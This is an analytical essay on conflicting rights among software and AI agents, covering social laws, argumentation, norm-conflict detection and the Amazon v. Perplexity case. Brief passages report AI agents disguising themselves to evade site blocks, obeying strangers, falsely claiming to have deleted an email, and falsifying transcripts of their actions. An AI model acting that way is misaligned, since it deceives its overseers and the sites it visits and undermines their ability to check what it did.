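Since conflicts are awkward to resolve, designers could try to prevent them before any agent starts. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz made the best-known proposal for doing this in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). Their social laws forbid certain actions in certain situations, as a traffic code does. A law that forbade everything would prevent all conflicts, so they also require a law to be useful, meaning that each agent can still reach its goals by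 some lawful plan, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. They proved that finding such a law is in general NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they identified conditions that make it easier.

For the log, a designer would find every situation in which the rules require an agent both to erase a record and to keep it, and change the rules to remove it, so the agents would never have to settle a conflict. But the designer needs a description of what every agent can do and might want, and on the internet nobody has one. Alonso (2002) objects in *Rights for Multi-agent Systems* that social laws are too restrictive where designers cannot completely specify the agents' activity beforehand.

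A simpler approach is to give the agents a ranked list of principles. In *Philosophical Agents*, Rose and Huhns (2001) suggest seven for a group of agents on a NASA mission. In order of priority, each agent should avoid harming the mission, avoid harming other participants, avoid harming itself, make progress towards the mission's goals, follow established conventions, pursue its own goals and be efficient. Each principle applies only where it doesn't conflict with an earlier one. Rose and Huhns contrast such lists with prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and repaying kindness, which hold in general but aren't ranked.

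The list works for a spacecraft because every agent on board shares the mission. The customer, the shop and the buyer have no shared mission for the first principle to protect. The second principle forbids harm to participants, but the customer and the shop would both be participants, and the agent has to harm one of them. Ranking the principles does little to settle a conflict between two claims that fall under the same principle.

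### Rights as a middle way

Several researchers in the 1990s wanted something looser than a social law that would still let agents rely on one another. Norman, Sierra and Jennings, in *Rights and commitment in multi-agent agreements* (1998), give the example of an agent that wants to put questions to the members of a special interest group. It can send the questions without permission, but the group may then block its messages. Instead, the group's representative grants it a right to ask, and if the agent uses that right, it must send the group a summary of the answers. The agent doesn't have to ask, and nobody has to plan in advance which members will reply.

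In their formal language, everyone bound by an agreement must avoid destroying any condition that a right's holder needs to use it. If the shop had a right under such an agreement to present the log in court, the buyer's agent would not be allowed to erase the log first. Agents also cannot agree that one of them will do something impossible. For a combined agreement, however, the rule requires only that each part be possible separately. A shop's agent could therefore agree to sell its last washing machine to one buyer and also to another. It could not then honor both commitments. Steiner's test would have revealed this conflict, because it applies to the duties together.

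A shop's agent that has agreed to two sales but can complete only one needs to know to whom it owes each obligation. Ordinary logics of obligation express only that somebody ought to do something. In the mid-1990s, Krogh and Henning Herrestad wrote obligations that also name a counterparty, the person who can demand performance. The agent could then work out whom to ask for release from one of the sales, and whom to compensate if neither buyer agreed.

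Alonso's version of a right is stronger than Norman and colleagues', because it obliges the rest of the group to help the right's holder as well as not to interfere. *Right-based Coordination for Environments with Changing Complexity* (Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow, 2013) requires the group to prevent any interference with the right and eventually punish whoever is responsible. An agent whose partner breaks the terms can therefore call on the group for help.

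The duty to help makes the right worth having, but on an open network no specific party has to provide the help, which is the problem O'Neill raised.

### Arguing about a code with gaps

No code of rights covers everything, so Alonso (2004), in *Rights and Argumentation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, combined rights with argument. This let agents reason about the rules that constrained them. Alonso (2014), in *Actions and Agents*, explains the procedure by comparing it with ordinary negotiation.

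In a negotiation, one agent proposes a deal, typically offering to do one thing if the other does something else. The other can accept, make a counteroffer or refuse, and a refusal ends the exchange. In an argument, an agent that refuses also gives its reason. The first agent can then attack that reason or use what it has learned to make a better proposal. Strict rules determine which arguments are valid and how different types of argument rank. Both agents commit in advance to the result, so an agent that can find no flaw in the other's argument has to accept it.

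Alonso's example is about hanging things on walls. The first agent has a picture, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, and it needs a nail. The second has a mirror and a nail. The first agent asks for the nail. The second refuses and explains that it needs the nail for its mirror. This tells the first agent what the second is trying to achieve, so it points out that a screw and a screwdriver would hold the mirror just as well. The second agent finds nothing wrong with that and swaps its nail for them, and both the picture and the mirror go up. In a plain negotiation, the refusal would have ended the matter. (The second agent's plan also called for a hammer, which it didn't have, so it was in trouble from the start.)

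The argument succeeded because the two goals were compatible, and the goals in a rights conflict can be compatible too. Suppose a code requires agents to erase personal data when the person asks, and to keep any record needed for a pending court case, but doesn't cover records that fall under both rules. The customer's agent asks the buyer's agent to erase the log. The shop's agent objects that the log is evidence. The customer's agent replies that the file names and request times are enough to prove what happened, so the addresses can be erased. The shop's agent answers that the list contains one invented customer, added by the shop to identify stolen copies, and that this entry proves where the list came from. The customer's agent then proposes keeping the invented entry and erasing the real ones. If the shop's agent can't find a flaw in this proposal, it has to agree, and the three agents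 have filled a gap in the code.

The shop's agent might instead insist that the court will reject any edited log. Whether it will depends on the court, and the agents can't establish that by arguing with each other. If the shop's agent is right, the agents have run out of alternatives and need a ranking of the two rules, which the code doesn't contain.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect this approach with social laws. They use argument to work out what it is rational for agents to do with and without such laws, and they treat the question as partly about the facts and partly about what to do. The disagreement about the edited log shows why an agent needs both kinds of reasoning.

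### A test at a simulated junction

Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow tested rights in a traffic simulator. Cars approached a junction with traffic lights from four directions, on roads with one or two lanes each way. New cars arrived at one of four rates, which made eight scenarios for each of three types of driver.

The free drivers tried to reach their exits using a program that rewarded speed and penalised crashes, but took account only of what was in front of the car. The norm-following drivers obeyed the lights, kept to the correct lane for their turn, and stopped if another car got in front of them in the junction. The drivers with rights could enter on a green light or whenever the junction was empty. They had a right to drive wherever they wanted and a right not to be obstructed while in the junction.

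On the single-lane roads, the norm-following drivers and the drivers with rights had no crashes. The free drivers had 30 crashes in the first setting and 666 in the fourth, where about one in six cars that entered the junction crashed. The two-lane results follow.

| Drivers | Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Left the junction | 1,346 | 2,185 | 5,053 | 4,064 |
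| Free | Crashed | 217 | 429 | 2,495 | 8,336 |
| Norm-following | Left the junction | 1,585 | 2,622 | 6,371 | 6,371 |
| Norm-following | Crashed | 12 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| With rights | Left the junction | 1,592 | 2,634 | 6,525 | 6,508 |
| With rights | Crashed | 4 | 25 | 37 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, two thirds of the free drivers who entered the junction crashed. Their average speed fell to 3, compared with 22 for the drivers with rights and 23 for the norm-following drivers (the paper gives no units). Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow conclude that agents with rights do as well as norm-following agents in complex situations while keeping their autonomy, but they call the results very preliminary.

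The free drivers consider only what is in front of them and will obviously do badly at a crossroads, so the comparison with the norm-following drivers is more informative. In settings 3 and 4, about 2% more cars got through the junction when the drivers had rights than when they followed norms, on both types of road. With two lanes, the drivers with rights crashed less often than the norm-following drivers in the first two settings and more often in the last two. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied from run to run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

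Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. According to the paper, a new car arrived every 50, 100, 300 and 500 time steps in the four settings, which should mean fewer cars each time, but the number of cars goes up. For the norm-following drivers in the fourth two-lane setting, it reports more cars leaving (6,371) than entering (6,045). The second figure is probably a misprint for 6,405.

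More seriously for this question, the drivers never argued, even though their rights could conflict. A car is allowed to enter an empty junction on red, and another driver's light may turn green while the first car is still crossing. The second driver then has a right to enter, and the first has a right not to be obstructed. The paper does not explain which right gives way. The simulation therefore gives some support to the idea that a looser code can work about as well as a strict one, but it provides no evidence that agents can settle a conflict by exchanging reasons.

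### Finding a conflict while the agents are running

Two rules can each make sense when a designer writes them and conflict only after a particular series of events. *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) shows how this happens in an electronic marketplace with separate activities for registration, negotiation, contracts, payment, delivery and leaving. An event in one activity can create an obligation in another. For example, when a seller has accepted an offer in the negotiation activity and the buyer has paid in the payment activity, the seller acquires an obligation in the delivery activity to hand over the goods. But something else the seller did may have led to a rule that forbids it to deliver anything to that buyer.

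Vasconcelos and colleagues use the word "conflict" only when one rule requires an action that another forbids, because the agent then breaks a rule whatever it does. If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, they call this an inconsistency, since the agent can comply with both by not using the permission. This distinction is reasonable for an agent trying to obey the rules, but less satisfactory for someone who holds a right, because a privilege isn't worth much if using it breaks another rule.

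The algorithm finds conflicts by unification, a standard technique from automated reasoning. It tries to fill in any blanks in two rules so that the actions they describe become identical. Suppose one rule obliges every agent to deliver copper but leaves the destination blank, while another forbids a particular agent to deliver anything to the docks. Filling in "the docks" as the first rule's destination and "copper" as the second rule's cargo makes the actions match, so that agent is both obliged and forbidden to deliver copper to the docks. If the actions can't be made to match, the rules don't conflict.

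The algorithm then narrows the prohibition and leaves obligations unchanged. If the prohibition has blanks, the algorithm keeps it but adds an exception for the case where the rules overlap. If the prohibition is about one fully specified action, the algorithm drops it. In a worked example, an agent has failed to honour an earlier contract, so the system forbids it to pay a certain partner for any item at any price. But the agent is already obliged to pay that partner 2 euros for one item and 20 euros for another. The algorithm keeps the prohibition and adds exceptions for those two payments. The algorithm goes through the stored rules only once for each new rule, so it remains practical as the number of rules grows.

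This is close to Steiner's view of rights, because the conflict disappears once someone specifies the rules more carefully. But the designer chooses which rule to narrow. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the same method could narrow obligations or permissions instead, depending on what the system requires.

The same two claims over the log can lead to different outcomes, depending on how a programmer words them. Suppose a programmer enters the customer's right as an obligation to erase any record that contains her address, and the shop's right as a prohibition on erasing any record of the agent's visit. The algorithm finds that both cover the log and makes an exception to the prohibition, so the agent erases the log. Another programmer might enter the shop's right as an obligation to keep records of the visit, and the customer's as a prohibition on keeping her address. Then the agent keeps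 the log. If a third programmer writes both rights as obligations, one to keep and one to erase, the algorithm finds no conflict, because it only checks prohibitions against obligations.

The algorithm doesn't create a duty to make up for the overridden right. But it stores the exception, which shows what displaced the prohibition. A designer who agrees with Waldron could use that record to generate a further obligation, such as erasing the log as soon as the court has finished with it.

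### Vocabulary, ranking and honesty

All these methods need the agents to have a good deal in common before they meet, starting with a shared vocabulary. Unification matches symbols, so it would not match a rule about "erasing" a file with a rule about "deleting" it. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that messages use a shared language, and Alonso lists explicit, shareable definitions of concepts among the things researchers still had to develop.

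Language models have made mismatched vocabularies much less of an obstacle, since a model can recognize that "erase" and "delete" usually mean the same thing. But they may have replaced that obstacle with a subtler one, in which two agents use the same word and interpret it differently. The customer's agent might interpret erasing the log to include erasing its backups, while the buyer's agent does not. Two older programs with mismatched vocabularies would probably have failed to reach an agreement, and someone might have noticed, whereas two language models could agree to erase the log and leave the backups in place.

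The agents also need an agreed ranking of rules, and language models don't obviously help with that. Vasconcelos and colleagues put obligations first by default, Rose and Huhns rank seven principles, and Alonso's procedure depends on an order among types of argument. In each case, a designer chose the ranking for everyone. The buyer and the shop have no common designer, and each would prefer a ranking under which it wins. They could adopt a ranking by contract or join a platform that imposes one, but they would then no longer be in the open tier.

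Honesty is the most demanding requirement. Alonso reports that, for negotiation to work well, researchers typically assume that agents don't try to make others believe falsehoods, act on what they believe, keep their agreements, and accept an offer when they are indifferent. He admits that these assumptions are not intuitive and that many real agents pursue their own interests. Argument is meant to solve this problem, but much of it remains. An agent that wants to keep its nail can say it needs the nail for a mirror even if it has no mirror. The other agent can check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, but this helps little if the reasons are false.

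The rule that an agent must accept any argument in which it can find no flaw is especially risky with language models, because failing to find a flaw may only mean that the agent isn't very good at finding them. If the shop can afford a better model than the customer can, its agent will probably produce more arguments that hers can't answer, and she could lose her right because the shop's software is better.

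The two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues gives some idea of how language-model agents respond to arguments about rights, although it wasn't designed to test this. Jarvis refused to edit a stored email despite a researcher's argument for doing so, while Ash conceded far more to Alex than his complaint justified. Both agents were arguing with humans, and two cases can't show which response is typical. Nobody seems to have run a more direct experiment, in which language-model agents with different owners argue about conflicting rights under an incomplete code and an independent judge checks whether the better reasons win.

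Even perfectly honest agents could settle only the claims that their owners have the power to give up and have authorised them to drop. The shop's agent can drop the shop's demand for the log if the manager has allowed it to, but it can't drop the customer's demand, and the customer who complained can't speak for the others on the list. If the agents decide to keep the log, those people still have their claims, and the buyer's agent could ask them to waive those claims only by using addresses it was never supposed to have.

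## May a user's agent enter a website whose owner forbids it?

Suppose the washing-machine shop changes its terms of use to forbid customers from sending software to shop for them. The buyer has an account there and could log in to compare prices herself, but she gives her agent the password and sends it instead. She and the shop agree about what the agent did, but disagree about whether it needed the shop's permission as well as hers.

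Judges have probably examined this conflict more closely than any other between an agent's owner and a third party. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser can shop for its users, and parts of the case were still pending in December 2026.

### What the shop and the buyer claim

The shop bases its case on owning the server, and it states its conditions for letting other people in in its terms of use. Amazon takes this view of Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and began to block it in September 2026. An Amazon spokesperson compared such assistants to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

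According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and shows products without the personalisation built into Amazon's pages. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage. The complaint about login details concerns customers' security as much as Amazon's, since each company that holds a password is another place a thief could steal it from.

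The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called Amazon's suit a "bald attempt" to keep customers from using its browser because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. A shop has an interest in its advertising income, but that interest does not give it a right to have customers look at the advertisements. A customer who scrolls past them wrongs nobody, and the shop would need a further argument to show that she wrongs it by having software do so for her.

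The buyer's account gives her the privilege of seeing members' prices and placing orders, and she thinks the choice of tool is hers. She already uses a browser that the shop did not choose, and perhaps a password manager. The shop replies that it granted the privilege and can attach conditions to it. To win in principle, she needs an immunity that prevents the shop from withdrawing her access merely because she uses it through an agent. The proposal in *Delegation Rights* would give her something close to that. Existing law mostly does not, although it may leave the shop without an effective way to stop her.

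### A file that asks programs to stay out

A site owner who wants programs to stay away usually begins with robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site. Each entry names a program, or uses an asterisk to mean every program, and lists the parts of the site the program should not fetch. A compliant crawler downloads the file first, checks for an entry that applies to it and skips the listed pages.

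If a program requests a page listed in the file, the server still sends it unless the owner has added a separate barrier, such as a login or a CAPTCHA. The file also depends on programs using their real names. An owner can spot PerplexityBot, one of Perplexity's crawlers, in the server's log if it identifies itself by that name, but a program that identifies itself as Google Chrome looks much like a person using Chrome.

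Legally, robots.txt seems to matter mainly as evidence of what the owner wants. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the American federal anti-hacking law, prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over the copying of public profiles, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, indicated that this prohibition does not cover pages anyone can read without logging in. A robots.txt rule is unlikely to change that. It might help to prove a breach of contract, but only against someone who had agreed to follow it.

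Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, say that most scrapers, the programs that copy material from websites, respected robots.txt and still do. They say that early AI agents, among which they count PerplexityBot, ignored it and hid the traces that sites use to recognise programs. They cite an August 2025 report in which staff at Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to evade sites' instructions.

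This evidence mostly concerns programs that collect pages in bulk, and it includes no compliance rate for agents that run errands for one person. That rate would be difficult to measure because an agent on OpenClaw can operate a browser in which its owner is already logged in, so its visit looks like a customer's in the site's log. People also disagree about which visits to count. The convention developed around crawlers, and a developer can argue that an agent isn't crawling when it opens a single page at its owner's request. On this view, the buyer's agent could ignore the file without breaking the convention.

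Many owners no longer rely on asking agents to stay out. Cloudflare offers any site a free test that tries to keep programs out, and X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers soon find a way around each new barrier. Instead of relying on barriers, owners can sue.

### From trespass to anti-hacking law

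The early American cases treated an unwanted program as a trespasser. Bidder's Edge, a website that let shoppers compare auctions from several sites, used a crawler that visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, roughly 1.5% of eBay's traffic. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The court relied on trespass to chattels, the old legal wrong of interfering with someone's movable property.

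The judge barred the crawler even though it had not brought eBay's servers down. He worried that if he allowed it, other companies would send crawlers too, and together they might overload the servers. The order was an early answer to the problem of small contributions to a large harm.

Three years later, California's Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent emails criticising Intel to tens of thousands of its staff and ignored a demand to stop. The court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the emails had neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired their operation. It did not count the time staff spent reading and discussing the emails as an injury to the computers. To win such a claim in California, a server's owner must now show that the unwelcome visitor harmed the system or posed a real threat of harm to it.

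The buyer's agent checks one price list, so the shop would probably lose a trespass claim against her. The shop might have a better chance against a company whose software sent thousands of agents at once. Pattison and colleagues think that reports of overloaded sites could strengthen such claims, but they note that suits remain rare because the owner has to prove harm.

The shop could also sue the buyer for breach of contract, since she presumably accepted its terms when she opened the account. But suing customers individually would drive them away. The shop would much rather stop the company that makes the agent, but that company may never have agreed to the shop's terms.

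Anti-hacking law looked more promising for site owners. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the main precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook's users had given it their passwords. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that the company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. If the same rule covered AI agents, a site could object in writing and then bring a hacking claim if the agent kept entering.

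### Amazon sues Perplexity

According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says the dispute began in November 2024, when a Perplexity shopping tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. In August 2025, Amazon detected Comet, Perplexity's new browser, in its store. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can search for and buy products. Amazon says it told Perplexity to stop and that Perplexity responded by releasing new versions that avoided detection.

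Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised its Comet browser as Google Chrome while the browser's agent entered customers' private accounts.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial if the party requesting it seems likely to win and meets some further conditions. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She treated the two permissions as separate requirements, so a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. On that reasoning,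 the washing-machine buyer's agent would also have needed the shop's permission. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while considering Perplexity's appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause on 17 March.

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that one could see the user as giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said that a law from 1986 was "not really built" to consider AI. According to Stockopedia, he also asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

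### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The three judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) is the fullest account of their opinion.

1. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. That word covers people and organisations. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot itself be the one who accesses Amazon.
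2. To access a computer means to enter the system or some part of it. The judges took this definition from *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of 2021.
3. Perplexity's servers do not enter Amazon's. Comet runs on the user's own computer, asks Amazon for a page and displays it, like any browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do on the page. The two companies' servers never communicate directly.
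4. Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers by means of the Assistant either, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, gaining entry. The user enters, with the Assistant's help.

The judges added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly (the rule of lenity). They were concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. They rejected the California claim for much the same reasons as the federal one. They also thought that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

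The first step establishes only that the agent isn't a person, which doesn't settle who is using it. The argument depends on the third and fourth steps, which concern where the software runs and which computers exchange messages. Amazon answered these in a December 2025 filing, summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). It argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving even when it works through a user's computer.

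The judges seem to be right that Perplexity doesn't itself enter the website, just as someone who guides a friend through a building by telephone, telling her which door to open next, doesn't enter the building. But the guide still has something to do with her visit, so the ruling is more doubtful under the California statute, which also applies to a person who causes unauthorized access. Perplexity's instructions do seem to cause the browser to request particular pages. The judges answered that the user causes the access, but the user and Perplexity can both cause it.

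The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because, on the facts before them, the users accessed the site through their own computers. The rule from that earlier case therefore survives, and a site can still revoke the access of a company that enters its system directly.

### What the judges left undecided

In an appeal over a preliminary injunction, judges assess who is likely to win on the evidence collected so far. The judges acknowledged this and limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking statutes. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including trespass and other torts, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of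 service.

In Hohfeld's terms, the judges thought Amazon probably lacked one claim against one company. They did not say that Amazon's customers have a privilege to use agents on its site, let alone that Amazon has a duty to let the agents in. Amazon can still build barriers, and its contracts with its customers still stand.

The customers may even be worse off in one respect. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to them if Perplexity isn't liable. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a site that wants to sue over the access would have to sue the user. Goldman is uneasy about both possible outcomes. If courts enforce every condition a site writes, people could incur serious liability by visiting a page without first reading its terms. If courts don't, a site that has stated its wishes clearly gets no help, even though sites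 need some legal means of resisting hostile traffic.

Goldman also compares the case with an older one, in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. On his reading, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for example by routing their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself on several legal theories. A provider may therefore be liable itself if it helps its users enough, but nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

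### The case since August

Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider the August ruling. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the ruling in place.

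Amazon then relied more on its contracts. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeal judges something inconsistent with what its own servers showed.

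At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

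Both developments can be consistent with the August ruling. If Perplexity's employees operated Comet on Amazon's site, they were its users, and a court might treat their visits as Perplexity's own. If the phone version contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the third step of the judges' argument doesn't apply to it. Amazon still has to prove these claims, because a judge who lets a claim proceed has not decided that it is true.

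### The argument for delegated access

Pattison and colleagues, writing in July 2026 between the injunction and its reversal, think courts are the wrong place to settle the matter because the available laws date from a time when automated visitors were mostly scrapers. They argue for three principles, the first of which, delegation, is that a user who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised.

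They reason that a delegate needs no right of its own. A hospital that ignores the person making medical decisions for an incapacitated patient is ignoring the patient's authority. Likewise, a shop that turns away a buyer's agent is restricting the buyer. As in *Delegation Rights*, the agent could do only what the buyer has authorised and may do herself.

Sites can reply that they are free to stop a customer from lending her account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gets nothing for itself and was never going to become a customer. That is true of the agent, but its provider, a company such as Perplexity, may earn fees from the visit, learn what people buy and influence which shop they choose. Pattison and colleagues would say the provider breached the delegation if it used the visit to collect training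 data. But they would not let a site exclude an agent merely to protect itself from competition, so a shop might have to admit the agent of a company that hopes to replace it.

Under the second principle, transparency, sites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that somebody has authorised them, perhaps with a digital signature. Under the third, proportional restriction, a site may limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm, by the mildest means that works, and only if the limit does no more harm than good. A site could restrict agents to reduce server load, prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy, and a forum meant for humans could also keep agents out. The volunteers who banned TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been editing Wikipedia in March 2026, acted consistently with these principles.

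Sites have several objections:

- **Cost.** Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate twenty times as much traffic as a person would. If the site lives on advertising, nobody sees the advertisements that were supposed to pay for it. The paper would allow restrictions based on cost and suggests that agents could make small payments for what they read. That seems a fair answer for a large shop, which can set a limit or a price, but a volunteer project may find a ban much easier to run.
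- **Fraud.** A shop may be unable to tell a customer's agent from a thief with her password. Digital credentials would help with that, but they would not show that the agent is still doing what the customer wants. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents with perfectly genuine owners obeyed strangers. A stranger who took over the buyer's agent in the same way would arrive at the shop with valid credentials, so a shop has some reason to restrict even an honest customer's agent, for instance by asking her to confirm each purchase.
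- **Disguised traffic.** On the sites that Cloudflare protects, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. If sites had to admit users' agents, the operators of these crawlers would have every reason to pass them off as such. Pattison and colleagues would let sites block any program that fails to identify itself properly.
- **Ownership.** Companies in the United States generally have no duty to help their rivals, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The paper accepts that courts are unlikely to open sites to agents under that precedent and wants legislators to change the law. It also points out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which likewise change how a user receives a page.

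Agents disguise themselves partly because of the present rules. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so developers whose agents would otherwise be banned have a motive to make them look like Chrome. Site owners then find programs that hide their identity and reasonably conclude that they should trust none of them. A duty on agents to identify themselves would probably fail unless site owners also had some duty to admit those that did, and owners can't be expected to admit agents they cannot recognise.

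The case for delegated access looks good when an identified agent is doing an ordinary errand in its owner's account. But someone has to decide whether a particular ban is proportionate. On an open network the site's owner decides first, and a buyer finds out when her agent fails to complete the purchase.

### An agent that chooses its own destination

The Assistant in the August case acted on fairly definite requests. Suppose the buyer tells her agent only to keep the household running. Three weeks later, it concludes from the repair bills that the washing machine is failing. It picks a shop that she has forgotten about and that forbids agents, logs in to her old account and looks at prices. Did the buyer access the shop's server?

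The opinion does not directly address more independent agents. The judges noted that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently, since it relied on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. A later court could treat that as essential and refuse to extend the ruling to an agent that chose its own destination. But other parts of the argument would still hold, because even a more independent agent is not a person under the statute, and if it works through a browser on the buyer's laptop, her computer is still the one communicating with the shop.

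The statute requires that somebody access the computer intentionally, which is hard to establish here. The buyer arguably intended whatever visits the job required, much as someone who sends a parcel intends it to travel by whatever roads the courier takes. That is plausible if the shop welcomes agents, but less so if it forbids them and she didn't know that her agent would go there or that the shop had such a rule. Nobody at the provider chose the shop either. Quite possibly, then, nobody accessed the server intentionally in the sense that a criminal statute requires, and the shop would have to rely on some other law, such as contract law or the rules on liability for damage.

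The result could change if the same agent ran in a data centre, because the provider's servers would then contact the shop directly. The main finding behind the August ruling would be missing, and the case would look more like *Power Ventures*, even if the buyer had named the shop, the model and the price. So an agent with great freedom on a laptop might fall under the August ruling more easily than one following exact instructions on its provider's servers, although the shop would receive the same requests from both. A provider could improve its legal position by moving the browser onto its customers' computers, without changing what its agents do at the shop.

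## How can a violation be detected when nobody sees the whole network?

The judges in Amazon's case knew whose software had visited the store, which accounts it had used and where it ran. The washing-machine shop may know none of this, since its server log might show only that someone's browser fetched a customer list at 3 a.m.

Before the shop can hold anyone to account, it has to notice that the list left the server, recognise that fetching it violated somebody's claim, and prove to other people whose agent fetched it. These tasks need different information, so the shop may manage one and fail at the others.

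To notice the event, the shop needs a log and a reason to look at it. Recognising an infringement is harder, because the log entries for the customer list and the price list both show only that a visitor asked for a file and the server sent it. A server doesn't normally record who was entitled to give permission for each file, whether they gave it, or what it covered. Even if the shop knows all this, it can establish only an infringement, because whether it was also a violation depends on the visitor's reasons, which a log rarely shows.

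Proof has to convince people who don't trust the shop. The shop controls its own log, so it could have invented the entry, and the buyer can say so. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, uses the term "he-said-she-said situations" for disputes like this, in which two computers accuse each other of having failed.

### Why each party sees too little

When several administrators share a network, each can observe only her own machines. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, adds that the administrators may be business competitors and reluctant to share what they know. In the washing-machine case, the shop sees the requests, the buyer sees her agent's final report, and the provider sees the text that passed through its model. The customer whose address leaked doesn't learn of it until a stranger writes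 to her.

Much agent traffic also looks human, especially when agents use their owners' logged-in browsers. A shop that expects only human visitors may mistake an agent copying its catalogue overnight for a human customer.

Names help only if they are hard to change. Free Haven's *The Difficulty of Accountability* explains that simple measures often work where membership is stable and everyone knows everyone else, because anyone who misbehaves gets a permanent bad reputation. On an open network, an owner can replace a name that has a bad reputation with a new one. Shared names cause trouble too. In 2026, many of OpenAI's test agents used the same password for an internal store of software packages, so the password alone could not show which agent had acted.

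The shop could ask the agent what it did, but the answer may be false. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Ash claimed to have deleted an email that was still on the server. An investigator would normally check such a claim against the transcript of the agent's actions, but the transcript may be false too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some passages, for example by making the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale.

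Some harms don't appear in any single log. Suppose an agent collects one fact about a customer from each of fifty websites. Each site receives an ordinary request, and only someone with all fifty logs could see that somebody is compiling a file on her.

### A log that other people can check

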